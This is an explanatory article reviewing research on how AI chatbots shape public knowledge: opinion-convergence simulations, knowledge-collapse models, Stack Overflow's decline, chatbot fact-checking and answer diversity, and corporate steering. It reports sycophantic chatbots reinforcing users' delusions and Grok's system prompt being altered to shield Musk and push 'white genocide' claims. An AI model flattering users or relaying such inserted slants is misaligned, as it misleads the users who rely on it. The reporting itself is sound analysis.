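Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people began with opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum: whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling was a political disaster, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the court. In each round, they consulted the authority, which could see the group's opinions, and then updated their own.

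Opinions converged on all four topics. The groups finished near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the two extreme positions. In the Ginsburg debate, a population that started out divided into two camps agreed almost completely after 200 rounds.

The instructions probably contributed to this. The researchers told the simulated people that the authority was an expert, and asked them to state their updated beliefs in fewer than ten words. The simulated people also had to take an unambiguous stance and could not say that the issue was complex, which makes a moderate consensus less likely. None of them received new evidence about the topic, so the simulation could not show whether people would ignore such evidence.

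Language models' opinions also become less varied when the models don't interact. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), AI agents that worked alone for ten rounds lost 44% of the variance in their opinions, with nearly all of the loss between the first and second rounds. Agents in groups lost 70% to 86%, depending on how the researchers connected them. Interaction therefore did narrow opinion, but a simulation without a solo comparison will exaggerate its effect. Groups that include people may keep more of their diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which people and AI systems revised stories. The groups made up only of AI systems lost diversity, while the mixed groups better balanced creativity and diversity.

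Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through a public website over about a year. They analysed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users, focusing on ideas related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they arranged the concepts from the conversations in a tree, with broad themes dividing into narrower ones. They took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the size of the smallest branch containing both. The diversity score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical.

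If a feedback loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when OpenAI replaces a model with one trained on newer human data. The researchers had enough data to check three such updates, and on their main measure the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three. Gradual changes, such as a slow shift in who uses the site, should not cause the trend to change suddenly on the day of an update. Other measures gave mostly the same result, but the results for the last GPT-3.5 update were ambiguous.

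The trends over the whole period were less consistent. The diversity of value-related ideas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The researchers thought that users moving some kinds of work from one model to the other would not fully explain the difference. They also followed the most active 1% of users. After controlling for language, date and other factors, they found that model updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, though only two of the results were statistically significant.

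Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why diversity drops at the updates. An update changes what a chatbot can do and how it writes, so it might change what people ask even if the new model learned nothing from earlier users. The data also record what people wrote about, not what they believed. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for tax questions will discuss fewer ideas without having changed their mind about any of them. The researchers propose randomised trials, perhaps using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.

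### Loops between one person and one chatbot

Lock-in can happen with just one user and one AI. The condition is then λ1λ2 > 1, so at least one of them must trust the other more than itself. A sycophantic chatbot can easily meet that condition, because it gives the user's opinion more weight than its own information.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined logs of real conversations in which users had developed delusions, often that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a great scientific discovery. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. This is more direct evidence of a loop than the WildChat trends, because it tracks beliefs as they pass between user and chatbot. But the conversations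 were chosen because they involved delusions, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Adapting a chatbot to each user could therefore protect variety across society while making individuals harder to correct. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) reports a simulation of 100 authors writing with AI assistance. Diversity of style ended about three times higher when the AI adapted fully to each author than when it adapted only to the population. That simulation is about language, and variety of belief is less reassuring because people can hold many different beliefs that are all false.

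Political camps could become stuck in a similar way. Suppose companies sell one AI system to conservatives and another to progressives, and each system learns which arguments make its users distrust the other system. A third system might be more accurate and win most bets on elections and inflation figures, yet gain few converts, because people would ask the system they already use how to interpret its record. The companies might then focus on undecided people, who are easier to persuade, until hardly any were left. People would still disagree about many things, but evidence would rarely change their minds.

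### Retraining speed and specialised systems

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model in which the speed of the loop affects how much people learn. People in this model receive all their evidence at the start. They then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to, who mostly belong to their own group, and with the output of an AI that trains on everyone's beliefs. They end up agreeing with or without the AI, but the AI changes how far their shared belief is from the one they would reach if they pooled their evidence perfectly.

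If the AI retrains slowly enough, its developers can choose a mix of training data that reduces the distance in a wide range of societies. If it retrains too quickly, there is practically no such mix, because the AI keeps absorbing beliefs it has just helped to shape, including the distortions that come from people listening mainly to their own group.

Training data that favours a majority adds to the problem. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, its fair share of the training weight is two thirds. Once the majority's share exceeds four fifths, learning is worse with the AI than without it, at least when both groups rely on it equally. Giving the minority extra weight helps only when the groups are moderately separated, and can do harm when they mix freely or hardly mix at all.

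Specialised AI systems improve learning on every topic if each one trains only on people with first-hand knowledge of its topic, and replacing them with a single general system makes learning worse on at least one topic. This result assumes that people with first-hand knowledge of a topic rely on its specialised system more than outsiders do. A local health service might meet this condition, but most people now take questions on every subject to the same few chatbots.

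### Why good advice can reduce what a community knows

Qiu and colleagues assume that people never stop taking measurements. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider what happens if AI gives people less reason to do so.

In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular situation. A doctor has to understand how a disease works and also find out what is wrong with this patient, and the patient's symptoms are no use to a doctor who knows nothing about diseases. The same effort often produces both kinds of knowledge. A programmer who tracks down and fixes a rare bug in their own system also learns something that could help thousands of others, but the programmer's reward comes almost entirely from the fix.

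When an AI gives people good personal advice, they put in less effort because they already have what they were working for. Each of them is better off at first, since they get a good answer for less work. But a programmer who relies on the AI, for example, no longer writes an explanation, and everyone who would have learned from it loses out.

General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases appear and new software replaces old. The model measures the stock of general knowledge by how precisely it describes the current state of the world, and updates it as follows:

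next stock = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + C))

X is the current stock, C is what people contribute during the period, and Σ² is how much the world changes. If Σ² is 0.1, a stock of 5 holds steady when people contribute 5 each period, because 1/(0.1 + 1/10) = 5. If AI advice reduces their contributions to 2, the stock falls to 4.1 in the next period and eventually settles at about 3.6.

In the full model, contributions fall below 2 as the stock of general knowledge shrinks. General knowledge makes personal effort more worthwhile. For example, a doctor who understands diseases learns more from examining a patient. With less general knowledge, people have less reason to make an effort, so they contribute less and the stock shrinks further.

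Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by less than 4%, more accurate advice lowers the stock of general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. If it reduces effort by more than 4%, a community's stock can fall to zero, because below a certain level people contribute too little to maintain it. More accurate advice raises that level, and beyond a critical accuracy the stock falls to zero however large it was at the start.

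That is a very strong response to incentives, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar do not estimate how strong the response is in any real community. They suggest that effort responds less to incentives in medicine, where professional standards require everyone to learn a certain amount. It could respond much more on a website where people answer strangers' questions for free. The trap also becomes less likely if people can contribute to general knowledge without working so hard on their own problems.

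### When worse advice would be better

More accurate advice can make people worse off in the long run even when the stock of general knowledge does not collapse. At first, better advice helps more than the resulting loss of general knowledge hurts. But as accuracy rises, further gains improve decisions less, and further losses of general knowledge do more damage because less of it is left. Under a technical condition on how much people already know about their own situation, welfare rises with the accuracy of the advice up to a point and then falls.

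Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar therefore propose limiting the precision of AI advice by adding random noise to it. If a community is already in danger, the regulator would first block all AI advice, so that people had to work things out themselves and rebuild the stock of shared knowledge. It would then allow advice up to the level of precision that maximises long-run welfare.

This limit would be very hard to justify to a patient who received a deliberately blurred diagnosis. In the model, a policy's value is its average welfare over an unlimited future, so the people who go without advice during the rebuilding count for nothing. A doctor would probably give them more weight. The limit would also be hard to enforce on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

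The regulator would also have little room for error. In a very large community where a 1% fall in reward cuts effort by 5%, the best level of precision is five sixths of the level at which collapse becomes certain. Nobody knows how to measure either level for a real profession.

The model also supports a gentler policy, which is to improve the sharing of the general knowledge that people produce. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. For example, a hospital could let its doctors use the most accurate AI available and pay them to publish what they learn from unusual cases. This would restore some of the lost contributions without making anyone's advice worse.

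### What has happened to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, as evidence that this process has begun. They rely on a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), that study found that activity on the site fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The largest falls were in posts about the most popular programming languages.

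The decline has since gone much further. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German AI site, gives these monthly figures from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

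The database omits deleted questions, which may be one reason other counts differ. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives a count of 25,566 for December 2024.

AI did not start the decline in Stack Overflow questions, which began around 2014, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* points out. The number of questions nearly halved in the more than eight years before ChatGPT appeared, then fell by 99% in the next four. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) found a similar mixture of causes on a smaller sister site about the Ethereum blockchain. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, but the share of accepted answers that came from users with the highest reputation scores had already dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, before AI could have driven those users away.

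People can ask fewer questions without any loss of shared knowledge. If a thousand beginners stop asking how to sort a list, no knowledge is lost, because the answer is already available. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than two million questions about 30 programming languages to see which kinds had disappeared. The researchers used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python, the most common language on the site. Three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions had fallen from about a third of the Python total to less than 7%, while advanced questions had risen from about 15% to 54%. The easy questions disappeared mainly from subjects that the site had already covered thoroughly, where AI systems had plenty of material to learn from.

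This pattern is reassuring only if the *number* of difficult questions did not fall, and it probably did. By then, the total across all 30 languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. If Python fell by the same proportion, advanced questions were roughly a fifth to a quarter below trend, even though their share had more than tripled. The decline looks far worse in the newest figures. If about 15% of the questions in November 2022 were advanced, there were some 16,000 that month. Even if every question asked in September 2026 was advanced, the number has fallen by around 94%.

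Who leaves also matters. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were disproportionately likely to withdraw. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* cites another study that found the opposite: newer users left while experienced ones stayed. If beginners leave, they lose a place to learn, but the site loses mostly repeated questions. The departure of experts leaves fewer people who can answer the difficult questions that remain.

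The company says its critics have misunderstood the figures. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's senior vice president of community as arguing that the knowledge still exists and programmers now get it in a different way. The old answers are still online, and AI systems have learned from them. But an answer written for a 2015 version of a program becomes less useful with each new release, and 969 questions a month will not replace many of those answers.

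The evidence on Wikipedia is milder. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Han and colleagues report that growth in views and edits has stagnated, again mostly for material that AI can easily supply. They also note that Reddit, where people go more for company than for answers, had no comparable decline. So people seem to be withdrawing from answering questions rather than from online communities in general.

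### When AI produces the knowledge itself

These figures support the model's claim that people who get good advice from AI contribute less to shared knowledge, but not its claim that decisions then get worse. Contributions have fallen furthest in programming, yet AI systems have become far better at it over the same years. The old stock of answers may not be out of date yet. But programmers also have other sources, such as manuals and published code, and an AI system can run a program to see whether it works.

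The last point is the basis of a serious objection to the model, whose basic version assumes that all new general knowledge comes from human effort. AI systems now produce some too, including mathematical proofs. If AI can discover things itself, a fall in human contributions may not matter.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar address this by extending their model to include synthetic data, which AI systems generate without human effort. They add a fixed amount of AI-made knowledge to the stock of shared knowledge in every period. The stock can no longer fall to zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it because people still reduce their own effort.

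Whether the community ends up knowing more or less than before therefore depends on how much AI contributes. In the earlier example, people contributed 5 each period and the stock was 5. Suppose they stop contributing altogether. The stock then settles at about 3.6 if AI contributes 2, and at about 6.2 if AI contributes 10.

The extension varies the accuracy of advice and the amount of AI-made knowledge separately, holding one fixed while the other rises. In reality, the same advances are likely to raise both, which weakens the pessimistic conclusion wherever AI can check its own discoveries, for example by verifying a proof or running a program's tests. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar accept that AI can produce real novelty in such fields. They expect much less from it where checking is slow or expensive, because a system that trains on its own unchecked output may only repeat itself.

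Much medical knowledge is of this second sort. An AI might propose a good treatment for a new disease within minutes, but someone still has to give it to patients and wait to see whether they recover. Finding out whether a teaching method works or why a town's river keeps flooding also takes observation. People who rely on AI for advice on these questions may stop recording the observations that would show when the advice is wrong.

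Even in programming, AI systems can produce knowledge without it being shared. When an AI system works out why a new piece of software crashes, the explanation usually stays in one customer's conversation. The next person with the problem must ask an AI to solve it again, whereas a Stack Overflow answer was open to everyone, including rival AI companies and anyone who wanted to point out a mistake. The company that runs the system may be able to learn from millions of such conversations. If it does, overall knowledge could keep growing while the part the public can read and correct shrinks.

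## Whether AI answers improve public knowledge or narrow it

The decline of sites such as Stack Overflow would matter less if people who now ask chatbots ended up better informed than before. Several writers argued in early 2026 that this will happen. They compare chatbots mainly with social media, where many people already get their news, and the comparison favours chatbots in several ways.

### The optimistic case

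In one version of the argument, published in March 2026, the British philosopher Dan Williams says that social media shifted influence from experts and editors to the public. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his view that language models are "a technocratising force", which returns influence to expert opinion. Williams thinks social media helped populists by showing voters views that established institutions had suppressed, and by making it easier to mobilise around those views, as the Ukrainian news site Hvylya reports. He doesn't think viral fake news brainwashed people.

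Williams compares chatbots to an old proposal by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. Lippmann thought the modern world was too vast for anyone to understand firsthand, so he wanted "intelligence bureaus" to assemble facts scientifically and explain them to citizens and policymakers. According to Hvylya, Williams thinks Western countries partly followed this plan after the Second World War, when they expanded their civil services and science agencies. Chatbots could explain the facts better. A health ministry writes one vaccine leaflet for everyone, but a chatbot can address the particular worry of a parent whose child reacted badly to an earlier dose, and it can keep answering for as long as the parent has questions.

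Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) argues that people often resist correction because admitting a mistake in front of others feels like a loss of status, and that experts on social media can be condescending or insulting. People can concede a point to a patient chatbot in private without feeling that loss of status.

Vox adds a commercial argument. Social media companies earn money from attention, so a flat-Earth video is more profitable for them than an astrophysics lecture if it attracts more viewers. AI companies want to sell their models to businesses, and a law firm won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong. AI companies therefore need models that can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Vox argues that it is hard to build a model that does this for businesses but tells people what they want to hear about politics.

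This incentive is stronger for some questions than for others. A law firm learns that a model invented a precedent as soon as a judge looks for it, but hardly anyone learns that an answer about rent control was one-sided. Free chatbots may also come to depend on advertising. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, point out that a free product funded by advertisers makes money by capturing users' attention.

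In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews divides communication technologies into those that drive people's pictures of reality apart and those that draw them together. The printing press drove them apart in sixteenth-century Europe, partly because scholars could compare texts side by side and see the contradictions. Social media drives them apart by giving each user a different feed. Matthews expects chatbots to draw them together, because companies train chatbots on very similar text, and the chatbots behave in much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context.

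Matthews's main example comes from January 2026, when a US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Elon Musk wrote on X that Good had tried to run people over. When a user asked Grok, his own company's chatbot, it answered that the video and eyewitness testimony did not support Musk's claim. Matthews found that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers.

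In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall argues that AI is making information easier to find and analyse, much as the printing press made it easier to obtain. Hall cites research by Snyder and Strömberg, which found that where American newspapers covered politicians more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less along party lines, and their representatives worked harder. If local newspapers could have these effects, a tool that explains any bill to any voter might have much larger ones.

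Hall also describes a failure in Japan, where AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because the models could read plenty of material on the party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. A voter would get a clear, well-explained recommendation with no sign that it depended on which websites the model could read. Hall thinks better access to news would fix this, and adds that many political disputes are conflicts of values that no amount of intelligence can settle.

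### Fact-checks and false beliefs

The optimists have some evidence from real use. Vox describes a study of more than 1.6 million requests in which X users asked the chatbots Grok or Perplexity to check a claim. The two agreed in a majority of cases and strongly disagreed in only a small fraction. Their agreement could partly reflect shared mistakes, so the comparison with professional fact-checkers is more informative. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But the researchers got that result through Grok's developer interface, not the version ordinary users were asking on X.

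The study also found that the chatbots moved users towards the conclusions in their answers. Other experiments cited by Vox found that talking to a language model about climate change or vaccine safety made people less sceptical of the scientific consensus.

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because many psychologists had thought that evidence hardly affects the people who believe them. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with 2,190 believers, including, according to Vox, people who denied the result of the 2020 US election. Each person described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for accepting it, and a chatbot then argued against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

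A 20% fall lowers a confidence rating of 80 out of 100 to 64, so a typical believer became less sure without giving up the theory. That is still a large effect for one short conversation.

A follow-up casts some doubt on the idea that these conversations work mainly because people lose no status by conceding to a machine. In 2025 Esther Boissin and colleagues had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a chatbot, and told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. If status were the main reason, the supposed human expert should have done worse, but the conversations reduced belief by similar amounts either way. The chatbot's ready supply of relevant facts is a more likely explanation. This supports Williams, since it suggests that people change their minds when someone makes the effort to give them the right evidence.

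Ordinary use differs from these experiments in two ways. The researchers instructed the chatbot to change people's minds, and a chatbot with the opposite instructions could argue just as patiently for a falsehood. They also recruited people to sit through the conversation, whereas someone who is sure that vaccines cause autism may never ask, or may leave after the first unwelcome answer. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, because most people will go on reading little political news and large, lasting changes in public opinion are difficult to produce.

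### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, tried to estimate the effect on a whole population. The analysis appeared on 28 March 2026 and, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes, used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. Writing in UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes the method, in order to criticise it:

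1. Burn-Murdoch used language models to play the part of users, and told half of them what to believe, based on the survey answers.
2. The simulated users discussed a range of political subjects with each of the main chatbots.
3. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as an average, with a weight of 80% on their original opinion and 20% on the chatbot's answer.

Every chatbot moved users away from the extremes. According to Hvylya, Grok moved them towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. MediaCat UK's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* attributes this partly to training data, since chatbots rely heavily on sources such as Wikipedia.

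Some of the result follows from the arithmetic. Put political opinion on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and take one user at 2 and another at 8. The averaging rule gives these results:

| What the chatbot answers | First user ends at | Second user ends at | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to both users | 2.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 0 to both users | 1.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Each user's own opinion | 2 | 8 | 6 |
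| 1 to the first and 9 to the second | 1.8 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

Whenever a chatbot gives both users the same answer, the rule brings them a fifth closer together. This happens with a far-left chatbot as well as a moderate one, so convergence under this rule isn't evidence of moderation. The simulation can show where the chatbots' answers lie and whether they change to suit the user. If the answers are moderate and stable, people would converge even if they chose chatbots to match their politics. For example, if a user at 2 talks to a chatbot at 4, and a user at 8 talks to one at 6, the users move to 2.4 and 7.6.

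The table also helps answer the objection about sycophancy, which Rosen-Birch accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring. A chatbot that agreed with everyone would leave the distance between them unchanged. To drive people apart, it would have to express more extreme views than its users already hold. Some chatbots have done this in long conversations with people who developed delusions. Matthews suspects that this happens to a minority of users, after they have given the chatbot a lot of context, but admits that it may be more common.

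The 20% weight is the simulation's weakest assumption. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in *Science* on how well AI can persuade people, but Rosen-Birch objects that the researchers in that study had told the models to persuade. The study therefore does not support a 20% shift in everyone who asks an ordinary question. If the same weight applied to ten conversations in a row, it would remove 89% of the distance between any two people's views, and nobody expects ten chats about politics to do that. The simulation is reasonable evidence about what chatbots tell people with different politics, but it can't establish how much real people change their views.

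The comparison between AI and social media also has weaker support on the social media side. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), on the blog From Arse to Elbow, complains that Burn-Murdoch offers no evidence that social media is populist, and Rosen-Birch says that Burn-Murdoch's article relies on his earlier column for this claim.

### How many people ask, and how many believe

By 2026, a great many people consulted chatbots, so the answers they received could affect public knowledge. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, reports Pew Research Center surveys in which half of American adults had used a chatbot and a quarter used one daily. The most common use was searching for information, which 42% of adults did.

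News is a smaller part of this. *How Can You Trust the News?* (Battelle, 2026) summarises the Reuters Institute's annual international survey, which found that chatbots were the fastest-growing way to get news, but that more than half of respondents got their news mainly from platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Chatbots may have grown fastest because they started with so few users, and social media remains the main influence they would have to counteract.

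Someone can use a chatbot without fully believing it, for example by asking whether two medicines interact and then checking with a pharmacist. *Fortune* cited a Pew survey in which 10% of Americans already treated chatbots as a "truth oracle", a source that settles what is true, compared with the 42% who search with them (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'*). The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that most people who search with chatbots do not yet treat them as the final authority.

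Distrust of other sources could change that. Battelle reports that only 37% of people in the Reuters Institute survey trusted the news, and 25% of those in the United States. People who distrust the news don't necessarily trust chatbots more. Hall notes that a large majority of Americans are concerned about AI, and thinks it may take time for people to rely on it for political information even if companies remove its biases.

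The phrase "truth oracle" comes from Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has often criticised exaggerated claims about AI. He said in October 2026 that chatbots could become the default place to settle factual questions within a decade, though he thought this neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable. Companies are making chatbots more reliable by connecting them to tools that search the web and retrieve documents. Narayanan compared the change to the history of Wikipedia, which many people once distrusted and now regard as authoritative.

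Narayanan expects people to take virtually all straightforward questions, such as who is running for office, to chatbots, which would leave journalists with contested questions and narrative reporting. But chatbots would still depend on someone to find out who is running. Narayanan says the "real crisis" is that a publisher needs the chatbots' audience more than an AI company needs any one publisher, so licensing deals may pay less than the journalism is worth. Chatbots could then give accurate answers for some years while the reporting behind those answers shrinks.

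### How varied the answers are

People might become better informed on average and still meet a smaller range of claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured that range for 27 AI systems, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics. The topics included nuclear weapons, free speech and the Berlin Wall, as well as public figures and historical events from 12 countries. The researchers put 200 differently worded requests about every topic to each system, and used another model to split the answers into about 70 million separate claims. They then grouped the claims that meant the same thing and calculated

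diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. Ecologists use this measure, called Hill-Shannon diversity, to compare the variety of species in different places. If a system makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one of the four accounts for 85% of what it produces and the others for 5% each, its diversity is only 1.8, because a user will seldom meet the other three.

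Newer models generally scored higher on variety than older ones of similar size, except in the Chinese Qwen family. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains over their predecessors. The overall increase contradicts predictions that language models would offer an ever narrower range of claims.

Every system still scored below an ordinary Google search. For each topic, the researchers took up to 40 of the top web pages and analysed their claims in the same way. Search averaged 3,110, making it 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, the best system, which averaged 2,621. (A University of Copenhagen press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly reports that GPT-5 was 18.7% less diverse than search; the correct figure is about 16%.) The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages missed more of the available claims than the samples of AI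 answers did.

Most systems were much further behind. Models working from memory averaged 940. With access to web pages, the same models averaged about 1,600, roughly half the score for search. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so keep returning to the same material. A company that makes its chatbot more accurate by using a bigger model may therefore also make the chatbot's answers less varied.

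These figures describe the variety available to a population, not what one person reads. Few people who search for "democracy" open 40 pages, and since Google ranks the pages in much the same order for many users, a million searchers may read the same three. Search makes more variety available, but its users may not take in more than chatbot users do. The gap also doesn't contradict Kirsten and colleagues, who found little difference in the topics covered, since two accounts can cover the same topics but make different claims about them.

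The measure also doesn't account for whether claims are true, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity should be read alongside accuracy. Forty web pages about vaccines may contain more distinct claims than a chatbot's answers because some of the pages are wrong, and losing false medical claims is an improvement.

Another of their findings is harder to excuse in this way. Wright and colleagues compared the systems' claims about topics from eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly better for five of the countries, and the local version significantly better for none. Some of this is to be expected, because the researchers asked their questions in English. But an English speaker who asks about an event in another country will mostly learn how English speakers describe it. Claims that appear only in the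 local language may be accurate, and the user can't tell that they are missing.

Varied answers also do not guarantee that people will think in varied ways. For example, the trends in the WildChat conversations were mixed, even though newer models gave more varied answers over the same period.

### When agreement helps

American television is an example of what happens when most people get their facts from a few similar sources. ABC, CBS and NBC dominated the news from the 1950s. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of their newscasts, according to Charles Ponce de Leon's history of television news, which Matthews cites. With so few competitors, no network had much reason to differ from the others. They relied on politicians, diplomats and other official sources, and treated views outside a fairly narrow range as suspect.

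This gave Americans a broadly shared picture of events, so it mattered when the CBS newsreader Walter Cronkite came out against the Vietnam War. But such challenges were rare. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting racial segregation on buses. Matthews grants that the consensus was limited and slanted, and Vox notes that the same system helped the government wage war on the basis of lies.

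A few years after firing Smith, the networks accepted the same opinions about civil disobedience in the South, because the mood of the country and of the newsrooms had changed. People outside the newsrooms caused much of that change, and they did not need a network's permission to march. A shared mistake is much less dangerous if people have somewhere else to gather evidence and make their case.

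Williams accepts most of this. In a passage quoted by Hvylya, Williams says expert opinion is "often biased and wrong". Williams also accepts that chatbots might reduce the diversity of ideas in society. Williams calls the post-war decades a golden age of technocracy but says they had all the faults of the human technocrats in charge, and that the problems with Lippmann's plan remain. Williams and Matthews both describe their predictions as speculative.

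Whether agreement is good also depends on how people use their beliefs. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote among 1,001 people who are each right 70% of the time will almost always be right, as long as their errors are independent. If they all adopt the answer of an expert source that is right 90% of the time, each person is right more often, but the majority is wrong on one question in ten. Following the source is therefore clearly better for a parent deciding about a vaccine, but it could be worse for an electorate, which decides by majority vote.

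Real voters' errors are rarely independent, however. When a false rumour reaches half the country through the same feeds, a majority may believe it, and an expert source would then improve the vote as well. So the case for chatbots is strongest where experts have good evidence and many people are mistaken, as with vaccines and climate change. It is weaker where experts share a background or rely on the same few officials, as the television networks did in covering the Vietnam War.

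Chatbots have one advantage over television because people can question them, whereas a viewer in 1965 could not ask CBS for the best argument against its report. A commenter on the Language Log post found that AI systems did not side with climate sceptics but would present minority views on request. But being able to ask helps only people who suspect that another side exists, and those who have heard the same account everywhere have little reason to suspect it.

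AI answers may also weaken experts who misuse their position. *Power to the laypeople!* (Page, 2026) argues that AI will reduce experts' power over the public. One of its examples is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and answered critics by saying he was a doctor and a scientist. Page and Williams seem to disagree about whether experts will gain or lose power, but both could be right. A chatbot that reports what most specialists think makes their collective opinion more influential and makes it easier for a patient to find out that a famous doctor disagrees with them.

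Chatbots sometimes rely on sources much weaker than the expert opinion assumed so far. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, *The Washington Post* found that chatbots were drawing heavily on an obscure website run by one person for answers about the election. The networks of the 1960s, by contrast, employed newsrooms. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) reports that the site had no malicious purpose and happened to suit the way language models gather information, but that some of its errors appeared in chatbots' answers. ChatGPT cited the site far less once the *Post* had raised the problem, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it less after the article appeared, but Anthropic's chatbot cited it more.

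## Whether companies and governments can steer what AI systems tell people

The owner of that obscure election website influenced chatbots' answers without trying to, but companies and governments can deliberately shape what an AI system tells its users. This is called steering, and it can happen at any stage from the first training run to the answer the user sees.

### Where an owner can intervene

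A company first trains a model on text, much of it from the web, and then trains it further on the kind of answers the company prefers. Before each conversation, it gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. The model may also search the web with tools that the company built or chose. The company can later replace any of these parts without telling anyone.

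| What the company changes | What this can do | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Shift the model's answers across whole subjects, sometimes in one language more than another | Very little, though researchers can test for phrases the model has memorised |
| Later training | Make the model more cautious, more persuasive or kinder to one side | Only the effects, and only by comparing many answers |
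| System prompt | Change tone and opinions quickly and cheaply | The text, if the company publishes it or a user extracts it |
| Sources retrieved | Decide what evidence an answer rests on | The sources cited, but not the ones left out |
| Silent updates | Change any of the above for every user at once | Nothing, unless someone kept earlier answers to compare |

An update can substantially change how persuasive and accurate an AI system is, even when the product keeps its name. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o argue about British politics. The newer version moved people's opinions 3.5 percentage points further, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to later training, since the two versions are probably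 the same size. OpenAI may not have intended either change, but a user who knew only the name "GPT-4o" could not have noticed them.

### Changes to Grok

The best-documented cases of steering involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 a change to its system prompt shielded Musk from claims that he spread misinformation. The Decoder (2025) reports that after the change became public, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". In May another employee, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled the instruction.

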